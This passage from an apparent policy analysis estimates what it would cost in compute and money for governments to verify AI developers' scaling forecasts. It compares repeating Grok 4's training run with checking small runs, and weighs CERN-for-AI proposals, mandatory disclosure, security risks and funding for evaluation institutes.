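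The run would also take computing from other research. Repeating Grok 4's run would use as much computing as Lux, the first Genesis Mission supercomputer, could supply in four and a half years. Lux opened at Oak Ridge in November 2026 with just over 4,000 AMD chips, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*. Research like Lux's early projects would have to wait. These include designing fusion plants that are easier to maintain, modeling 3D-printed alloys, and forecasting river flow and temperature for power stations in the Tennessee Valley.

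The repeat would take 41 days on Solstice, or 11 per cent of a year. If the 297 projects in the Genesis Mission's first-year group shared a year of Solstice equally, the repeat would use up the shares of 34 of them. Some of those projects may need few chips, and the operators could fit them around the run. But a team that asks for the whole machine would need to explain why measuring one number about a 2025 model matters more than several dozen scientific projects.

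Lux may offer an easier route, because a testing team could buy time there without having to show that its work counts as scientific discovery. Half of Lux's 3.5 million node-hours a year go to Genesis projects and the rest are for sale. At 35 per cent utilisation, the half for sale could do about 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year, equal to 35 million H100-hours, or all the computing in the $100 million budget.

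### How far the frontier will have moved

Argonne's first phase takes 18 months to build. If contracts were ready in early 2027, the machine would open around mid-2028, three years after Grok 4. If the largest training run grew fivefold a year, it would by then use about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and Solstice would need 14 years to repeat it.

A repeat of Grok 4's run could still be useful as the largest run in a scaling ladder. Extrapolating from 5 × 10²⁶ to 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP is a factor of 125, well below the factor that Delphi covered. But the ladder and the larger run would have to use the same recipe, and no company is likely to be using its 2025 recipe in 2028.

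There will also be many more models to choose from. Epoch AI's median projection is 235 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030, with 61 in its conservative scenario and 528 in its aggressive one. These projections date from May 2025, and the pause in very large pretraining runs since then makes the higher numbers less likely. Even if there are only 61 models, an expensive repeat of one would leave the other 60 unchecked. For $10 million, a public program could check the small runs behind four of them, at $2.3 million each.

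### Existing budgets and a "CERN for AI"

Governments already spend sums of this size on AI computing, though for other purposes. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, puts the start of the Genesis Mission at $5 billion. A $10 million testing budget would be 0.2 per cent of that, but it would nearly double the budget of CAISI, which has $11 million for all its work.

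Some people want governments to go much further and build a "CERN for AI". CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where member states share machines that none of them would pay for alone. It spends more than 1 billion Swiss francs a year, so repeating Grok 4's training run once would use most of a year's budget at a laboratory of that size.

The proposals have little in common except the comparison with CERN. LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open datasets and models, petitioned in 2023 for an international facility with at least 100,000 AI chips to train open models and study their safety. The same year, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a multinational consortium to develop the most advanced AI, with a moratorium on such development by anyone else. Neither proposal included a cost estimate.

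The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, estimated that its proposed "CERN for AI" would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years. The laboratory would work on making general-purpose AI trustworthy. In February 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen used the same phrase for the public-private partnership behind the EU's AI gigafactories. Of the plans given that name, the gigafactory plan has come closest to being built.

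| Programme or proposal | Money | Purpose | Repeats of Grok 4's run it would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR operations centre | $35 million over five years | Coordinating computing and supporting users | 0.03 |
| AISI's annual budget | About $87 million | Testing finished models and safety research | 0.08 |
| Energy Department's 2027 request for seven AI supercomputers | $1.2 billion | Scientific discovery | 1.1 |
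| Public contribution to EU gigafactories | Up to €10 billion | Computing for researchers, public bodies and businesses | 10 |
| Centre for Future Generations' CERN for AI | €30 billion to €35 billion over three years | Trustworthy general-purpose AI | 31 to 36 |

A laboratory on the Centre for Future Generations' scale could set aside 1 per cent of its money for testing, or at least $345 million, which would pay for everything in the budget table except the last row. But the laboratory would also be developing large models and would have its own scaling claims to defend. LAION's idea of publishing everything would help more with this conflict of interest than public ownership would, because outsiders could then check the laboratory's ladder as they check Marin's.

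Governments could fund a programme to test companies' forecasts without building a CERN for AI. The case for building one depends on whether they want to develop advanced AI themselves.

### Would disclosure be cheaper?

Developers could easily comply with a law requiring them to publish the size, training FLOP and loss of every small run behind a forecast, because they already have the figures. For testing a forecast like OpenAI's for GPT-4, these figures would be more useful than $100 million worth of chips, because a team that had the chips but not OpenAI's training recipe could only train its own series of increasingly large models.

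Companies would object that the figures help competitors. A regulator could receive the figures in confidence, but then forecasters couldn't use them.

Someone would still have to check the disclosed figures. A regulator could check a sample of them, as financial auditors do with a company's transactions, by doing ten small runs for about $282,000. Disclosure and public computing therefore work better together, and the law would reduce the computing bill to close to the smallest budget in the table.

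### Could a public frontier run do harm?

Repeating a frontier training run produces a second copy of the model. Someone could steal it, or a later government could decide to release it. The company's data and code would also have to move to a machine with hundreds of users. Those are serious drawbacks for a test whose main result is a single loss value.

The team could reduce the risk by stopping before reinforcement learning, measuring the loss and deleting the parameters. That wouldn't protect the recipe, and staff would still learn how to train such a model. If anyone can download a model of similar ability by 2028, training another and deleting it adds very little risk. Otherwise, the government should have a much better reason to train one than curiosity about a scaling law.

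A public run might also add to competition between countries. A government with 100,000 chips and a team that can train frontier models has a national AI programme, even if it set up the team to check companies' claims. Rival governments couldn't easily confirm that purpose and might respond with programmes of their own. Inviting foreign observers would help, but it would make companies that regard their recipes as secrets even less willing to take part.

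These worries hardly apply to the small budgets. Epoch AI counted at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10²³ FLOP by May 2025, so another model trained with 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP would give nobody a new ability. The largest run that $10 million could buy would stay well below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for systemic risk, but the largest run that $100 million could buy would exceed it.

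### Would the money do more in evaluation?

At the top of the range, it probably would. Repeating Grok 4's run once would cost $1.13 billion and test one claim about one model. The same money would fund AISI at its current budget for 13 years, or CAISI for about as long at the $84 million a year that IFP recommends. Either institute could test hundreds of models in that time and might find dangerous abilities in some of them.

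A budget of $1 million to $10 million, however, pays for checks on developers' forecasts, which tests of finished models can't replace. A public ladder would also give the institutes models with known training compute to test. A government with only $10 million in total, roughly what the US has for CAISI, should still fund the evaluators first, because they test models that people are already using.

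### Would the results arrive in time?

A full repeat of a training run can't start until the company has settled its recipe, and it then takes as long as the original unless the public machine is bigger. In practice it would be years late, as a repeat of Grok 4 in 2028 would be. The result would still be some evidence about the company's forecasting record, but the company would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

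Checks on the small runs can be much faster, because the company finishes those runs before it starts the large one. A public team with 1,000 H100s could repeat all 81 in about 33 days. If a frontier run lasts three months or more, the team could start when the large run starts and publish its own forecast, with a margin of error, before the large model is finished. It would need to reserve chips and sign an agreement with the company beforehand. A decision on a NAIRR application alone can take three months, so a team that applied on the day the large run began might not get any chips until the run was over.
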